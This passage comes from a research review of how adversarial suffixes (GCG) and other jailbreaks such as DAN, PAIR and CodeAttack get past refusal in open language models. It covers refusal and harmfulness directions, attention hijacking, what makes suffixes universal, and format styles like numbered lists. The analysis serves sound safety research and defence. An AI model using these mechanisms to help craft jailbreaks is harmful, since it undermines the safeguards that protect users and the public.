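| Four BERT-family classifiers | MLP neurons and attention keys at suffix positions | Early layers for the neurons | Direct and indirect effects on the label |
| Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B (Yin and colleagues) | Heads that attacks suppress or strengthen | Mostly layers 0–3 and 5–12 | Effects on the refusal direction through chains of heads |
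| Llama-2-7B (He and colleagues) | Two heads and one MLP layer | Layers 21–26 of 32 | Direct effects on the next word |

Even methods that use the refusal direction can rank the same heads differently. In their backward step, Yin and colleagues followed only routes that pass through a head in every layer, which leaves out the residual stream's direct path, along which a head's output reaches later layers unchanged. Arditi and colleagues counted only that direct path when they selected eight heads in Qwen 1.8B.

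The components could still be parts of one process. Early neurons might create the suffix's signal, early heads might pass it on and weaken the refusal direction, and late heads might turn the result into words. But if suffixes worked this way in Llama-2-7B, the refusal head in layer 21 should become less active, and under GCG it did not. Either including failed attempts in the measurement masks the drop, or suffixes succeed there mainly by strengthening agreement. Repeating the measurement on only successful GCG prompts would help decide between these explanations. Restoring the compromised early heads to their normal values during the same attacks would show whether the suffixes depend on them.

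## Whether the model still judges the request harmful

A drop in the refusal signal has two possible explanations. The suffix may make the model represent the request as harmless, so the model doesn't refuse. We'll call this the lost-signal hypothesis. Or the model may still represent the request as harmful but answer anyway, because the suffix has broken the connection between that representation and refusal. We'll call this the unused-signal hypothesis. A defender could use the harm signal to detect the request and stop the reply only if the signal is still present.

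The best evidence that the model loses the harmfulness signal is that activations after a successful suffix look more like those for harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues saw this along the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found that activations in three larger models dropped along a direction meant to measure harmfulness. Ben-Tov and colleagues found a plausible cause, which is that the request's contribution to the attention output at the template tokens almost disappears from the early layers onward.

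Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model can comply with a request while a separate internal signal still marks it as harmful. This is the best evidence that such a signal can go unused. There is also a hint of this in GCG attacks, where the refusal head that He and colleagues identified in Llama-2-7B stayed fully active.

Measuring the refusal direction can't distinguish between these hypotheses. The direction is computed from data in which the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so it could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Separating the two requires cases where the model refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one.

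### Two signals at two positions

Zhao and colleagues noted that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing. The model can process the whole request by the request's last token, so something important for refusal must happen between that token and the last template token. They therefore compared the activations at these two positions.

They sorted plain requests, with no jailbreak, into four groups. Harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered formed two reference clusters. The informative groups were the mistakes: harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. For each activation $x$, they compared its similarity to the two clusters, which we can write as

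$$\Delta(x) = \cos(x, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(x, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

where each $\mu$ is the center of a cluster. If a position tracks harm, $\Delta$ should be high for harmful requests that the model answered and low for harmless ones that it refused. If it tracks refusal, the pattern should reverse.

At the last token of the request, the model's mistakes grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the last template token they grouped by what the model did. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens and the tokens just before the template. The last token of the request was the only position where the mistakes grouped by harmfulness in every model.

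The researchers point out that the result at the template tokens has another possible explanation. These tokens may also track harm, and the model may have made its mistakes because it misjudged the requests. Clusters alone can't rule this out, so the researchers then used steering.

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the cluster centers for harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. Zhao and colleagues report that it is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama2. Adding either direction made Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates can't show that the two directions represent different things.

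### The reply-inversion task

To separate them, Zhao and colleagues wrote a prompt that describes what a user wants, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Recognizing harm therefore calls for an agreeing answer. The researchers then steered the model along each direction.

| Request described | Answer without steering | Change | Answer with steering |
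|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | No | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Add the refusal direction | No |

The evidence that the harmfulness direction represents harmfulness is convincing. It makes a model refuse an ordinary request for a cake recipe, and also makes it say "Certainly" when asked whether the request could cause harm. If the direction only promoted words of refusal, it would have pushed the answer to that question toward "No", and if it only promoted agreement, it would not have caused refusals.

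The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret because "No" is itself a word of refusal. Zhao and colleagues conclude that adding the direction generally leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged, because the answer about the cake stays "No". But adding it also changes the answer about the bomb to "No", presumably because it makes that word more likely and not because the model now judges bomb-making harmless. The same effect would keep the cake answer at "No" even if the judgment had changed.

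A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary raised a related objection, that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues accepted that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by prompting refusal words that suit the context. They expected that if the prompt did not prescribe the two answers, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No". Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would better test whether the direction affects the model's judgment of harm.

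### What the harmfulness signal does during jailbreaks

Zhao and colleagues applied both measures to three kinds of jailbreak: adversarial suffixes, persuasion, and prompt templates such as role-plays. Overall, the refusal signal was low for jailbreak prompts, but for some of them the harmfulness signal stayed high without leading to refusal. Fine-tuning produced the same mismatch, since training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal.

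It is less clear how far this applies to suffixes. In the NeurIPS version of their abstract, Zhao and colleagues write that "certain jailbreak methods" lower the refusal signal without suppressing the harmfulness signal, but they do not say there that suffixes are among them. In their conference slides, they claim more broadly that models recognize jailbreak prompts as harmful and decide not to refuse them. The abstract's more cautious wording is closer to the results they describe.

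Zhao and colleagues also built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies prompts using the harm clusters. They tested it on successful jailbreaks of all three kinds and describe it as comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate safety model. They emphasize its advantage on persuasion prompts, of which it classified 75% correctly on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard. That result can't be assumed to hold for suffixes, because a persuasion prompt is a fluent rewrite that may convey the harmful meaning up to its last word, while a GCG prompt ends in gibberish.

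The position of the measurement matters even more for suffixes. Zhao and colleagues read the harmfulness signal at the last token of the user's instruction, just before the template. With a suffix attached, that would naturally be the last token of the suffix. At the last token of the original request, the signal would be the same with or without the suffix, because later tokens cannot affect the activations of earlier ones.

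### Why the position of the measurement matters

Causal masking prevents a suffix from changing the activations at the request's own positions, except in the trivial case where the tokenizer merges the end of the request with the start of the suffix. Any harm signal at those positions therefore remains whether the suffix is random, failed or successful. Finding it there is no evidence for the unused-signal hypothesis, because it would be there even if every later position had lost all trace of harm. The detector of Hu and colleagues used all positions, including those of the request, so its success against GCG prompts is weak evidence about what the suffix did.

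Role-plays and other jailbreaks that put text before the request can change the activations at the request's own positions, so it is informative if a harm signal survives there. A suffix can't change those activations, because causal attention prevents later tokens from affecting earlier positions. Comparing attack types at the end of the original request would therefore make suffixes look uniquely harmless to the signal.

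It is unclear how much of the harm signal reaches the positions after the request when a suffix is added. Some information about the request must reach the reply, because a successful suffix produces an answer to the question. But the reply tokens can get the topic by attending directly to the request, and they could encode that a question is about locks without encoding that it is harmful.

The studies differ in where they look:

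| Study | Position read | Result for suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Last template token | Similarity to the refusal direction falls to about the harmless level |
| Hu and colleagues | All positions, middle layers | Detector flags most GCG prompts, partly by construction |
| Zhao and colleagues | Last token of the instruction for harm, last template token for refusal | Tested, but the stated conclusion covers only "certain" jailbreaks |
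| Ball and colleagues | Last token of the instruction, including the jailbreak text | Similarity to the harmfulness direction falls |

### A weaker harm signal after GCG suffixes

Ball and colleagues studied 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests. To find a harmfulness direction, they asked ChatGPT to turn each harmful question into a harmless one with most of the same words, then took the average difference in activations at the last token. Matching the words keeps many differences in topic and style out of the direction.

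They checked the direction by adding it to harmless questions, which made the models refuse, for example, to recommend online gardening communities. But adding a refusal direction also makes models refuse harmless questions, so this check does not distinguish harm from refusal, and they did not run a test like reply inversion. Their direction comes from the position where Zhao and colleagues found harm rather than refusal, which is some evidence that it represents harm, although the two teams used different models.

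In Vicuna 13B, the similarity between the model's activations and the harmfulness direction rose quickly toward the end of a plain harmful request. With every successful type of jailbreak examined, the similarity at the end of the instruction was lower than with the plain request. Other models showed similar drops, though they were much smaller in MPT 7B, an older open model.

The GCG results come from Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen1.5 14B, where suffixes optimized for each request and model succeeded 85.5%, 86.4% and 58.8% of the time. GCG rarely worked on MPT, so Ball and colleagues excluded it from their results for that model. The missing data may explain why GCG is eleventh of twelve in a chart that seems to order attacks from the largest drop in harmfulness to the smallest, since the only other attack without an MPT result is last.

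The drop for GCG also needs a control, because the activation at the last position depends partly on the token there. A plain request typically ends in a question mark, while a GCG prompt ends in a fragment of code or a stray word. Testing random suffixes of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from ending in gibberish. Arditi and colleagues used that control for the refusal direction and found that random suffixes left the similarity high, but the harmfulness direction may behave differently.

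Across jailbreaks, the size of the drop in the harmfulness signal did not predict success, so a jailbreak can evidently get an answer without removing that signal. Hiding the request among poetry tasks lowered the signal more than almost any other method but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. A role-play as an "evil confidant" seemed to lower it less in Qwen and succeeded 96% of the time.

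### Removing harmfulness from the GCG shift

Ball and colleagues then tested whether they could counteract jailbreaks by subtracting a jailbreak vector $v$ from the activations at every position. Each vector is the average change that one jailbreak makes to the activation at the last token of the instruction, measured in a middle layer. They also made a version, $v'$, by projecting out the harmfulness direction, just as the refusal direction can be projected out of an activation. If subtracting $v$ stops attacks mainly by restoring the harm signal, subtracting $v'$ should be much less effective.

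The next table shows the results for the vector derived from GCG. Ball and colleagues tested it on 20 prompts from each of 12 or 13 jailbreak types. All of the prompts had succeeded before steering.

| Model | Attacks still succeeding, GCG vector subtracted | GCG vector without harmfulness subtracted | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0% | 46.5% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0% | 40.0% | 56.5% |
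| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 6.3% | 61.3% |

In the two Vicuna models, the GCG vector without the harmfulness direction was only moderately better than a random vector at stopping attacks, so much of its effect came from that direction. In Qwen, the vector still stopped almost 94% of attacks without that direction, so the GCG shift there contains something else that strongly affects refusal. It could be a change in the refusal signal that is independent of harm, as the unused-signal hypothesis would predict.

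This experiment has the same limits as Yu and colleagues' restoration of the refusal signal. It shows which parts of the GCG shift can stop an attack when reversed, but not which parts made the attack work.

Adding the vector is closer to what a suffix does. Ball and colleagues added the GCG vector to harmful requests without a suffix. Vicuna 13B then gave harmful answers to 78.6% of them, Vicuna 7B to 88.6% and Qwen to 92.9%, compared with 2.9%, 18.6% and 0% for random vectors. The average GCG shift is therefore enough to cause compliance when applied directly. Repeating this with $v'$ would show whether the shift still works when it leaves the harm signal unchanged. A high success rate would favor the unused-signal hypothesis, and a low one would mean that GCG needs to reduce apparent harm.

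### Harm signals during the reply

A model could lose the harm signal by the end of the prompt and recover it while writing. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked for this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. On the prompt side, they used the same two positions as Zhao and colleagues. On the reply side, they averaged activations over the first 32 tokens and computed two more directions:

$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{reply}} \propto \bar{x}_{\text{harmful reply}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless reply}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{reply}} \propto \bar{x}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmful reply}}$$

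The harmful replies came from the model with its refusal direction removed, so the refusals and the harmful replies were responses to the same requests.

They tested PAIR and two other attacks: DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which gives the model a persona without rules, and CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task. The results for successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B differed sharply:

| Prompt | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Signals during the reply |
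|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | Both high |
| DAN | High | Low | Both high |
| PAIR | Below the harmless level | High | Both high |
| CodeAttack | Near the harmless level | Low | Both moderate |

DAN fits the unused-signal hypothesis, while CodeAttack fits the lost-signal hypothesis, at least until the reply begins. PAIR does not fully fit either, because the harm signal is lost but the model answers despite a high refusal signal. The high refusal signal is also hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' finding that PAIR moves activations against the refusal direction. The choice of layer may explain the conflict, because Chua and colleagues show results from layer 27 of 32, and the refusal direction may have less influence so late in the model. In Qwen, DAN and PAIR differed less, and both had moderate to high harm and refusal signals.

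The layer also matters because the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B are similar around layer 12 and separate in the late layers. A measurement in the middle of the model may therefore mix the two. Ball and colleagues worked in middle layers of other models, where the separation could be quite different.

Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes harmful content as it writes it, even when it did not recognize the request as harmful. The signal measured in the reply does separate harmful replies from harmless ones, but a direction built from harmful and harmless replies should do this once the harmful words are in the text. The signal may therefore reflect only the topic of the words just written, without any renewed judgment of the request. The paper also plots the signal at the reply token where it peaked for each type of prompt, which makes it look stronger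 than an average would.

The refusal signal was high during DAN and PAIR replies even though the model was complying. Chua and colleagues suggest that the signal arrives too late to change a reply already under way, which is consistent with Qi and colleagues' finding that the opening tokens largely determine the rest. The high signal may also mean that the direction measures something other than refusal.

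Fine-tuning can make use of the harm signals by training the models to activate both directions together on harmful prompts and replies. This lowered the average success rate of four jailbreaks from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered the rates to 15.7% and 25.7%, so linking the signals gave a benefit beyond that of the data.

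However, these gains do not clearly confirm the mechanism. If the mechanism is right, the method should help most where the model has a strong harm signal that it fails to use. In Llama, harm signals were high during PAIR replies, yet the method did no better against PAIR (6.0%) than ordinary refusal training (4.7%). The signals were weaker under CodeAttack, where the method did much better (29.0%) than ordinary training (45.5%) but only slightly better than the original model (35.0%). The evaluation did not include DAN, the clearest example of an unused signal.

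Chua and colleagues did not include GCG either. They left out gradient-based attacks because Arditi and colleagues had already analyzed them. But Arditi and colleagues used only the refusal direction, so their analysis cannot show whether a separate harm signal remains. It is still unknown whether a GCG prompt would resemble DAN, PAIR or CodeAttack on these measurements.

### Suffixes alone

For suffixes, the evidence favors a partial loss of the harm signal. The signal remains intact at the request's positions but appears weaker by the last token of the suffix, at least in the Vicuna models and Qwen1.5 14B. The request's shrinking share of attention would explain this weakening. A complete loss of the signal is unlikely to fully explain the attacks, because the GCG vector could stop attacks on Qwen even without its harmfulness component. The refusal head in Llama-2-7B and the safety-aligned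 heads that Yin and colleagues found suggest that some safety-related activity survives, although neither result separates harmfulness from refusal.

A decisive experiment would measure the harm signal after the suffix and control for the gibberish. Researchers could pair each harmful request with a harmless version in nearly the same words, then run both with no suffix, a random suffix, a failed GCG suffix and a successful one. For a suffix $s$ and a position $p$ after the request, the quantity to compare is

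$$S_p(s) = \hat{h}^{\top}\big(\bar{x}_p(\text{harmful} + s) - \bar{x}_p(\text{harmless} + s)\big)$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the harmfulness direction scaled to length one, with any overlap with the refusal direction removed. Both terms contain the same suffix, so a constant effect of the gibberish cancels out. The lost-signal hypothesis predicts that $S_p$ falls close to zero only for successful suffixes. The unused-signal hypothesis predicts that it stays high for all of them while the refusal signal falls. To extend the comparison into the reply, the researchers would have to force the same opening words in every run, or the signal would pick up differences in the text.

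Asking the model whether the request is harmful would be less reliable. GCG selects suffixes that make the model begin its reply with agreement, so a suffix could produce "Certainly" in the reply-inversion task whether or not the model represents the request as harmful. The question would need neutral answer options whose meanings are swapped in half of the trials.

If $S_p$ does fall, researchers would still need to test whether the fall causes the jailbreak. They could take harmful requests without a suffix and lower only the harm signal at the template tokens, by as much as a successful suffix does. Changes along random directions would serve as a control. If the models then answered, the weaker harm signal would be enough to explain the jailbreak. If they still refused, the suffix must also act on refusal in some other way.

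## Why some suffixes work on many requests

A GCG search often optimizes a suffix for a single request, aiming for a response that opens by restating that request. Success on other requests does not affect the score. Many of the resulting suffixes still work on requests not used in the search. A suffix's universality is the fraction of different harmful requests on which it succeeds in one model, and it varies enormously between suffixes.

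Ben-Tov and colleagues tested 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each optimized for one request. They paired every suffix with 741 harmful requests, which made nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes succeeded on at least 2% of the requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%. A suffix might reach 2%, or about 15 requests, by working only on close variants of its own request, but that would not explain a rate of 60%.

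Ben-Tov and colleagues got their 1,200 suffixes from only 300 searches by including strings from intermediate steps, so some of the spread reflects how far each search had progressed. *SALSA* (2026) nevertheless supports a similar view, based on earlier attack research. It describes universality as a matter of degree for each suffix and treats successful suffixes as samples from a distribution.

### Stronger hijacking

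One explanation is that all GCG suffixes hijack the model's attention, and universal suffixes do so more strongly. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the dominance of 350 suffixes on 30 harmful requests, where dominance is the suffix's share of the attention output at the last template token. They averaged each suffix's dominance over the requests to get its hijacking strength. They then compared hijacking strength with universality using Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree and runs from −1 to 1.

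The two rankings were unrelated in the first and last layers. The correlation was highest in layers 18 to 21 and reached 0.55 at layer 20, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared layers on 10 of the requests and found similar values at layer 20 on the other 20, which makes it less likely that choosing the best of many layers inflated the result. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation across 100 suffixes was 0.62 at layer 21, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.74.

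A universal suffix succeeds more often by definition, so the correlation might only reflect a difference between successful and failed prompts. To rule this out, Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the comparison using only prompts that the model refused, and the trend persisted. This is a demanding check because the requests that the model refuses despite a highly universal suffix are probably the ones on which that suffix's hijacking is weakest. The trend was also similar when they used a single randomly chosen request, so hijacking strength seems to depend mostly on the suffix.

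The correlation of 0.55 is still moderate, since the ranking by hijacking strength accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the universality ranking (0.55² ≈ 0.30). The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because some of the 350 suffixes, which came from 300 searches, must share a search and therefore many tokens. Hijacking also grows as a search proceeds, and success presumably does too, so part of the correlation may reflect how far the search had progressed when each suffix was taken. Using one finished suffix per search would avoid both problems.

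When Ben-Tov and colleagues rewarded attention to the suffix during the search, average universality rose from 11.2% to 20.9% in Gemma2-2B, from 2.1% to 9.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 35.1% to 38.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This supports a causal role for attention, at least in the first two models. The gain in Qwen is about as large as the uncertainty in the averages, even though the correlation was strong in that model. Without this reward, average universality was also about 17 times as high in Qwen as in Llama, a difference not yet explained by hijacking.

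The arithmetic of a single attention head suggests why stronger hijacking would cover more requests. Suppose that request $q$ would send a refusal signal $r_q$ to the template tokens by itself. A suffix takes a share $a$ of the attention and contributes $-b$ with it, and the model refuses when the total is above a threshold $\tau$. The suffix then succeeds on every request for which

$$(1-a)\,r_q - a\,b < \tau, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r_q < \frac{\tau + a\,b}{1-a}$$

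With $\tau = 1$, a neutral suffix ($b = 0$) with a 50% share works on requests with a signal below 2, and one with an 80% share works on requests with a signal below 5. If the suffix also counteracts refusal with $b = 1$, these limits rise to 3 and 9. A suffix's universality is the fraction of requests with a signal below its limit.

Researchers could test this toy calculation on existing data. If only strength matters, a strong suffix should work on nearly every request that a weak one does, plus others, and two equally universal suffixes should work on mostly the same requests. If those two work on very different requests, the content of the suffix must matter too.

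### Styles that break refusal

*Unleashing the Unseen* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the leading explanation based on what the suffixes contain. It proposes that adversarial suffixes can carry features that are meaningful to the model, such as a response format, and that these features can be dominant enough to override safety training. The idea comes from research on image classifiers.

To test it, they learned suffixes from harmless data. They had Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 ordinary instructions, either as poems or as numbered points, and used GPT-4 to filter out anything harmful. For each style, they then looked for one suffix that would make a model answer any instruction that way. They tried each suffix on 500 other harmless instructions to see whether it imposed the style, and on 520 harmful requests to see whether it stopped the model from refusing.

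The learned suffixes took two forms. A token suffix is a string of real tokens, like those GCG produces. An embedding suffix is a series of vectors fed into the model in place of token vectors. In the table, people judged the style and GPT-4 judged whether the attacks succeeded.

| Model | Form | Point-by-point: style imposed | Point-by-point: attack success | Poem: style imposed | Poem: attack success |
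|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Embedding | 98.4% | 99.4% | 94.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Embedding | 94.6% | 93.6% | 83.8% | 5.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Embedding | 98.6% | 98.1% | 92.8% | 89.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | Embedding | 97.8% | 98.4% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Token | 86.8% | 67.8% | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Token | 88.6% | 88.3% | 74.2% | 66.8% |

In Llama-2-7B, a suffix trained only to produce numbered points bypassed refusal on almost every harmful request. A suffix trained to produce poems imposed its style nearly as reliably but rarely bypassed refusal. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern. Both suffixes bypassed refusal in Mistral and Vicuna, but Vicuna answers many harmful requests without any attack, so its results are weak evidence of what a style can do.

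### Vectors that nobody can type

The most striking figures in the table are for embedding suffixes. Unlike attack strings, these can use any vectors, including ones far from the vector of every real token. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) studies such attacks, in which the model's weights stay frozen and the input vectors can change by any amount. Only someone who runs the model can use an embedding suffix.

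Rounding an embedding suffix's vectors to the nearest real tokens rarely preserves its effect. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) studied a different attack, which keeps a reasoning model from finishing, and found that the rounding error was usually larger than the attack could tolerate. An embedding suffix therefore shows that some input could carry a feature strongly enough to break refusal, but not that a string of real tokens could.

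The two token suffixes in Llama-2-7B are the better comparison for that question. They imposed their styles about equally often (86.8% and 87.2%), yet one succeeded on 67.8% of harmful requests and the other on none. But each figure comes from a single suffix, the best the search found for that style. Suffixes optimized in the same way vary widely in how many requests they work on, so separating the effect of style from luck would require testing several suffixes per style.

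### Features in suffixes learned from harmful data

Zhao, Li and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, adding suffixes learned from 1,000 harmful requests and answers to harmless instructions. Some suffixes imposed a recognizable style on the replies. One embedding suffix made the model answer like a program written in BASIC, and another made it repeat itself. A token suffix for Llama-2-7B produced bullet points on 78.4% of harmless instructions and succeeded as a jailbreak on 77.8% of harmful requests. The researchers suspect that it picked up this style because harmful answers often consist of steps.

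These are selected examples, and Zhao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that other suffixes had no feature they could see. They suggest that such a suffix may have no feature, or one that people fail to recognize. The second possibility makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a suffix without a visible style would never count against it. In one of their examples, an embedding suffix associated with storytelling succeeded on 93.5% of harmful requests but led to a story on only 23.8% of harmless instructions, so storytelling probably does not explain its success.

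Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, found that suffixes made of real tokens also led to shared answer formats. They learned each suffix from a single request and answer, using Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. The four suffixes they list worked on 76% to 96% of requests not used in the search, and each produced the same format across different requests. One produced numbered lines, another a sequence of steps, and the other two the layout of a mathematical theorem. Putting more weight on format words during the search also made the suffixes work on more requests than GCG's did.

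Some of this formatting follows from the design, because the target answers began by announcing steps. The theorem layouts are more interesting because the target did not require them. But four chosen examples can't show how common such formats are, or whether a suffix needs one.

### Measuring the suffix's influence

To show that their suffixes dominate the model, Zhao, Li and colleagues compared its last hidden states, the final-layer vectors from which it predicts the first word of the reply. Let $H_p$ be this vector for the request alone, $H_s$ for the suffix alone and $H_{p+s}$ for both together. They computed the Pearson correlation between the entries of two such vectors,

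$$\rho(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(X,Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a vector's entries. If $\rho(H_s, H_{p+s})$ is larger than $\rho(H_p, H_{p+s})$, the combined state looks more like the state for the suffix, and they take this to mean that the suffix has more influence.

A row of 20 exclamation marks had a suffix correlation near zero, while GCG suffixes optimized for particular requests had a high one. In Llama-2-7B, the request dominated when combined with the embedding suffix for poems, with a correlation of 0.95 between the request's state and the combined state. For the point-by-point suffix, the suffix correlation was 0.78, higher than the request's. Suffixes learned from harmful data had a suffix correlation close to 1 and a low request correlation, according to the paper's text. The figure's caption reverses these two values, but it describes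 the result in the same way as the text, so it appears to have swapped the symbols.

A more basic problem is that the measure may largely restate the outcome. When the model refuses despite a suffix, it is about to write the same word as for the plain request, so the two states should be similar. When it answers with a numbered list, it may be about to write what it would have written for the suffix alone. A correlation of 0.95 for the poem suffix would then reflect the model's refusal without explaining why the model refused with that suffix but answered with the numbered-list one.

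Applying the measure to harmless instructions would be more informative, because both suffixes impose their style there. If the poem suffix dominates on harmless instructions but not on harmful ones, then refusal is overriding its influence. If it is weak on both, that alone would be enough to explain its failure.

### Whether content matters beyond strength

The dominant-feature account risks becoming circular. If a feature is judged dominant because it takes over the reply, its dominance cannot explain why it took over. The concept of a feature is useful here only if a suffix's content helps predict its success beyond what its strength already predicts.

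The suffixes for poems and numbered points both controlled the style of harmless answers, with success rates above 90%. Rates this close to the maximum can hide a large difference in strength. One suffix might be barely strong enough to set the style of a harmless answer, while the other might be strong enough to also work when the model tends to refuse.

Hijacking strength offers a graded measure that doesn't depend on the harmful reply. Researchers could learn many token suffixes for each of several styles, measure their dominance on harmless instructions, and fit

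$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{success}) = \alpha_q + \beta\,D(s) + \gamma_{f(s)}$$

Here $\alpha_q$ accounts for differences between requests, $D(s)$ is the suffix's hijacking strength, and $\gamma_{f(s)}$ is the effect of its style. If the $\gamma$ values are about equal, "feature" is only another name for strong influence. If numbered points still work better than poems at the same strength, content matters. One could also scale up the poem suffix's attention contributions to match those of the point-by-point suffix, and check whether the model then stops refusing.

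*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) suggests a way to build suffixes for such tests, because its search targets an internal activation instead of a fixed opening to the model's answer. On Gemma-2-2B, its suffixes drew harmful answers to 27.3% of 22 harmful requests, compared with 13.6% for standard GCG. On Qwen3-1.7B, the rates were 40.9% and 50.0%. These differences amount to three requests and two requests, respectively, so the methods performed about equally well. The same kind of search could look for suffixes that shift activations by the same amount in different directions.

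Answering in numbered points makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests, whether the style comes from a suffix or from fine-tuning. After Zhao, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 harmless answers written in numbered points, it complied with 72.7% of harmful requests. The rate was only 4.9% after training on poems and 0.5% after training on unselected harmless answers. For Llama-2-7B, the rates were 80.4%, 14.2% and 20.2%, respectively.

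### Newer tests of the feature account

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, studied styles in ordinary language. They removed wording such as "create a list of" from 2,134 harmful requests in seven benchmarks, leaving only the harmful subject. Of 36 models, 32 complied more often with the original wording. Removing the wording can also turn a clear request into a bare phrase that invites a vaguer answer, but the effect persisted in a separate experiment with styles that the researchers added.

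Two of their results connect the attention and feature explanations. Models that gave more attention to the style words than to the harmful subject tended to show a larger effect, with a Spearman correlation of 0.456. In the OLMo models, whose training data are public, the wording that led to compliance overlapped more with the instruction-tuning data. A style may therefore favor compliance because the model has seen it mostly in harmless requests that it learned to answer. Under the feature account, styles common in harmless training data should then make the most universal suffixes, a prediction that doesn't depend on the attack's outcome.

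Xiao and colleagues tested part of this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless instructions that asked for either lists or poems. Attack success rose sharply when harmful requests used the same style as the training data, and it rose further as that style's share of the data grew. Whether the style wording came before or after the request made little difference. Poetry can therefore help requests get past refusal too, so a style's effect depends on training. However, training on poems may also make the model respond more strongly to any request for a poem, so the experiment does not separate the style's content from the strength of the model's response to it. It also did not test optimized strings.

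The newest test, in *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026), uses GCG suffixes directly. The researchers had language models write pairs of stories, one expressing a concept and one its opposite, and subtracted the average activations to get directions for 1,036 concepts. They then optimized a suffix for each of 620 harmful requests in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and looked at which concepts changed most at the last template token. Most of the largest shifts were from safe behavior to its opposite, for example from resisting hypothetical framings to going along with them. Of the 60 shifts they list, only one, from wordy to terse in Llama, is clearly about style.

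That seems to count against the idea that suffixes work by carrying a style, but the method would miss many styles. Scherbakov and colleagues chose their concepts for relevance to AI safety, and they averaged activations over all requests before measuring the shift. Each request had its own suffix, so averaging would preserve what the suffixes have in common but mostly hide styles that differ between them, such as a list style in one and a theorem style in another.

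Scherbakov and colleagues then tested whether the direction of a shift matters or only its size. They kept the suffix in the prompt and pushed the activation at the last template token back toward the safe end of each of the five most affected concepts. As a control, they pushed it equally far in random directions. The table shows average harm grades, from 0 to 1, on 520 of the requests.

| Model | With suffix | Pushed toward safe concepts | Pushed in random directions |
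|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

In Qwen and Llama, the direction of the push clearly matters. Random directions still produced about a third of the drop in Qwen, which fits the earlier evidence that many kinds of disturbance can break an attack. The models refused at most 0.6% of 100 harmless prompts, so the push did not make them refuse everything. In Gemma, the suffixes rarely worked to begin with, so there was little to reverse.

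Moving the activation the other way, further toward the unsafe end, had much less effect. It raised the average grade only to 0.586 in Qwen and 0.363 in Llama, even though many of the suffixes had failed and left plenty of room for improvement. Reversing these shifts can therefore stop an attack, but a lack of them doesn't seem to be why some suffixes fail. Because each suffix was used for a single request, the experiment doesn't show whether the most universal suffixes move these concepts further than the rest. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* gives some reason to expect that they do, since it found a link between transfer and suppressed refusal.

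## Why some suffixes transfer to other requests and models

A suffix transfers when it succeeds on a request or model other than the one used in its search. Transfer between models is more surprising than transfer between requests because two models have different weights and often divide text into different tokens, and the search gets no feedback from the second model. Transfer between models could also make suffixes a threat to closed models.

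### How often suffixes transfer between models

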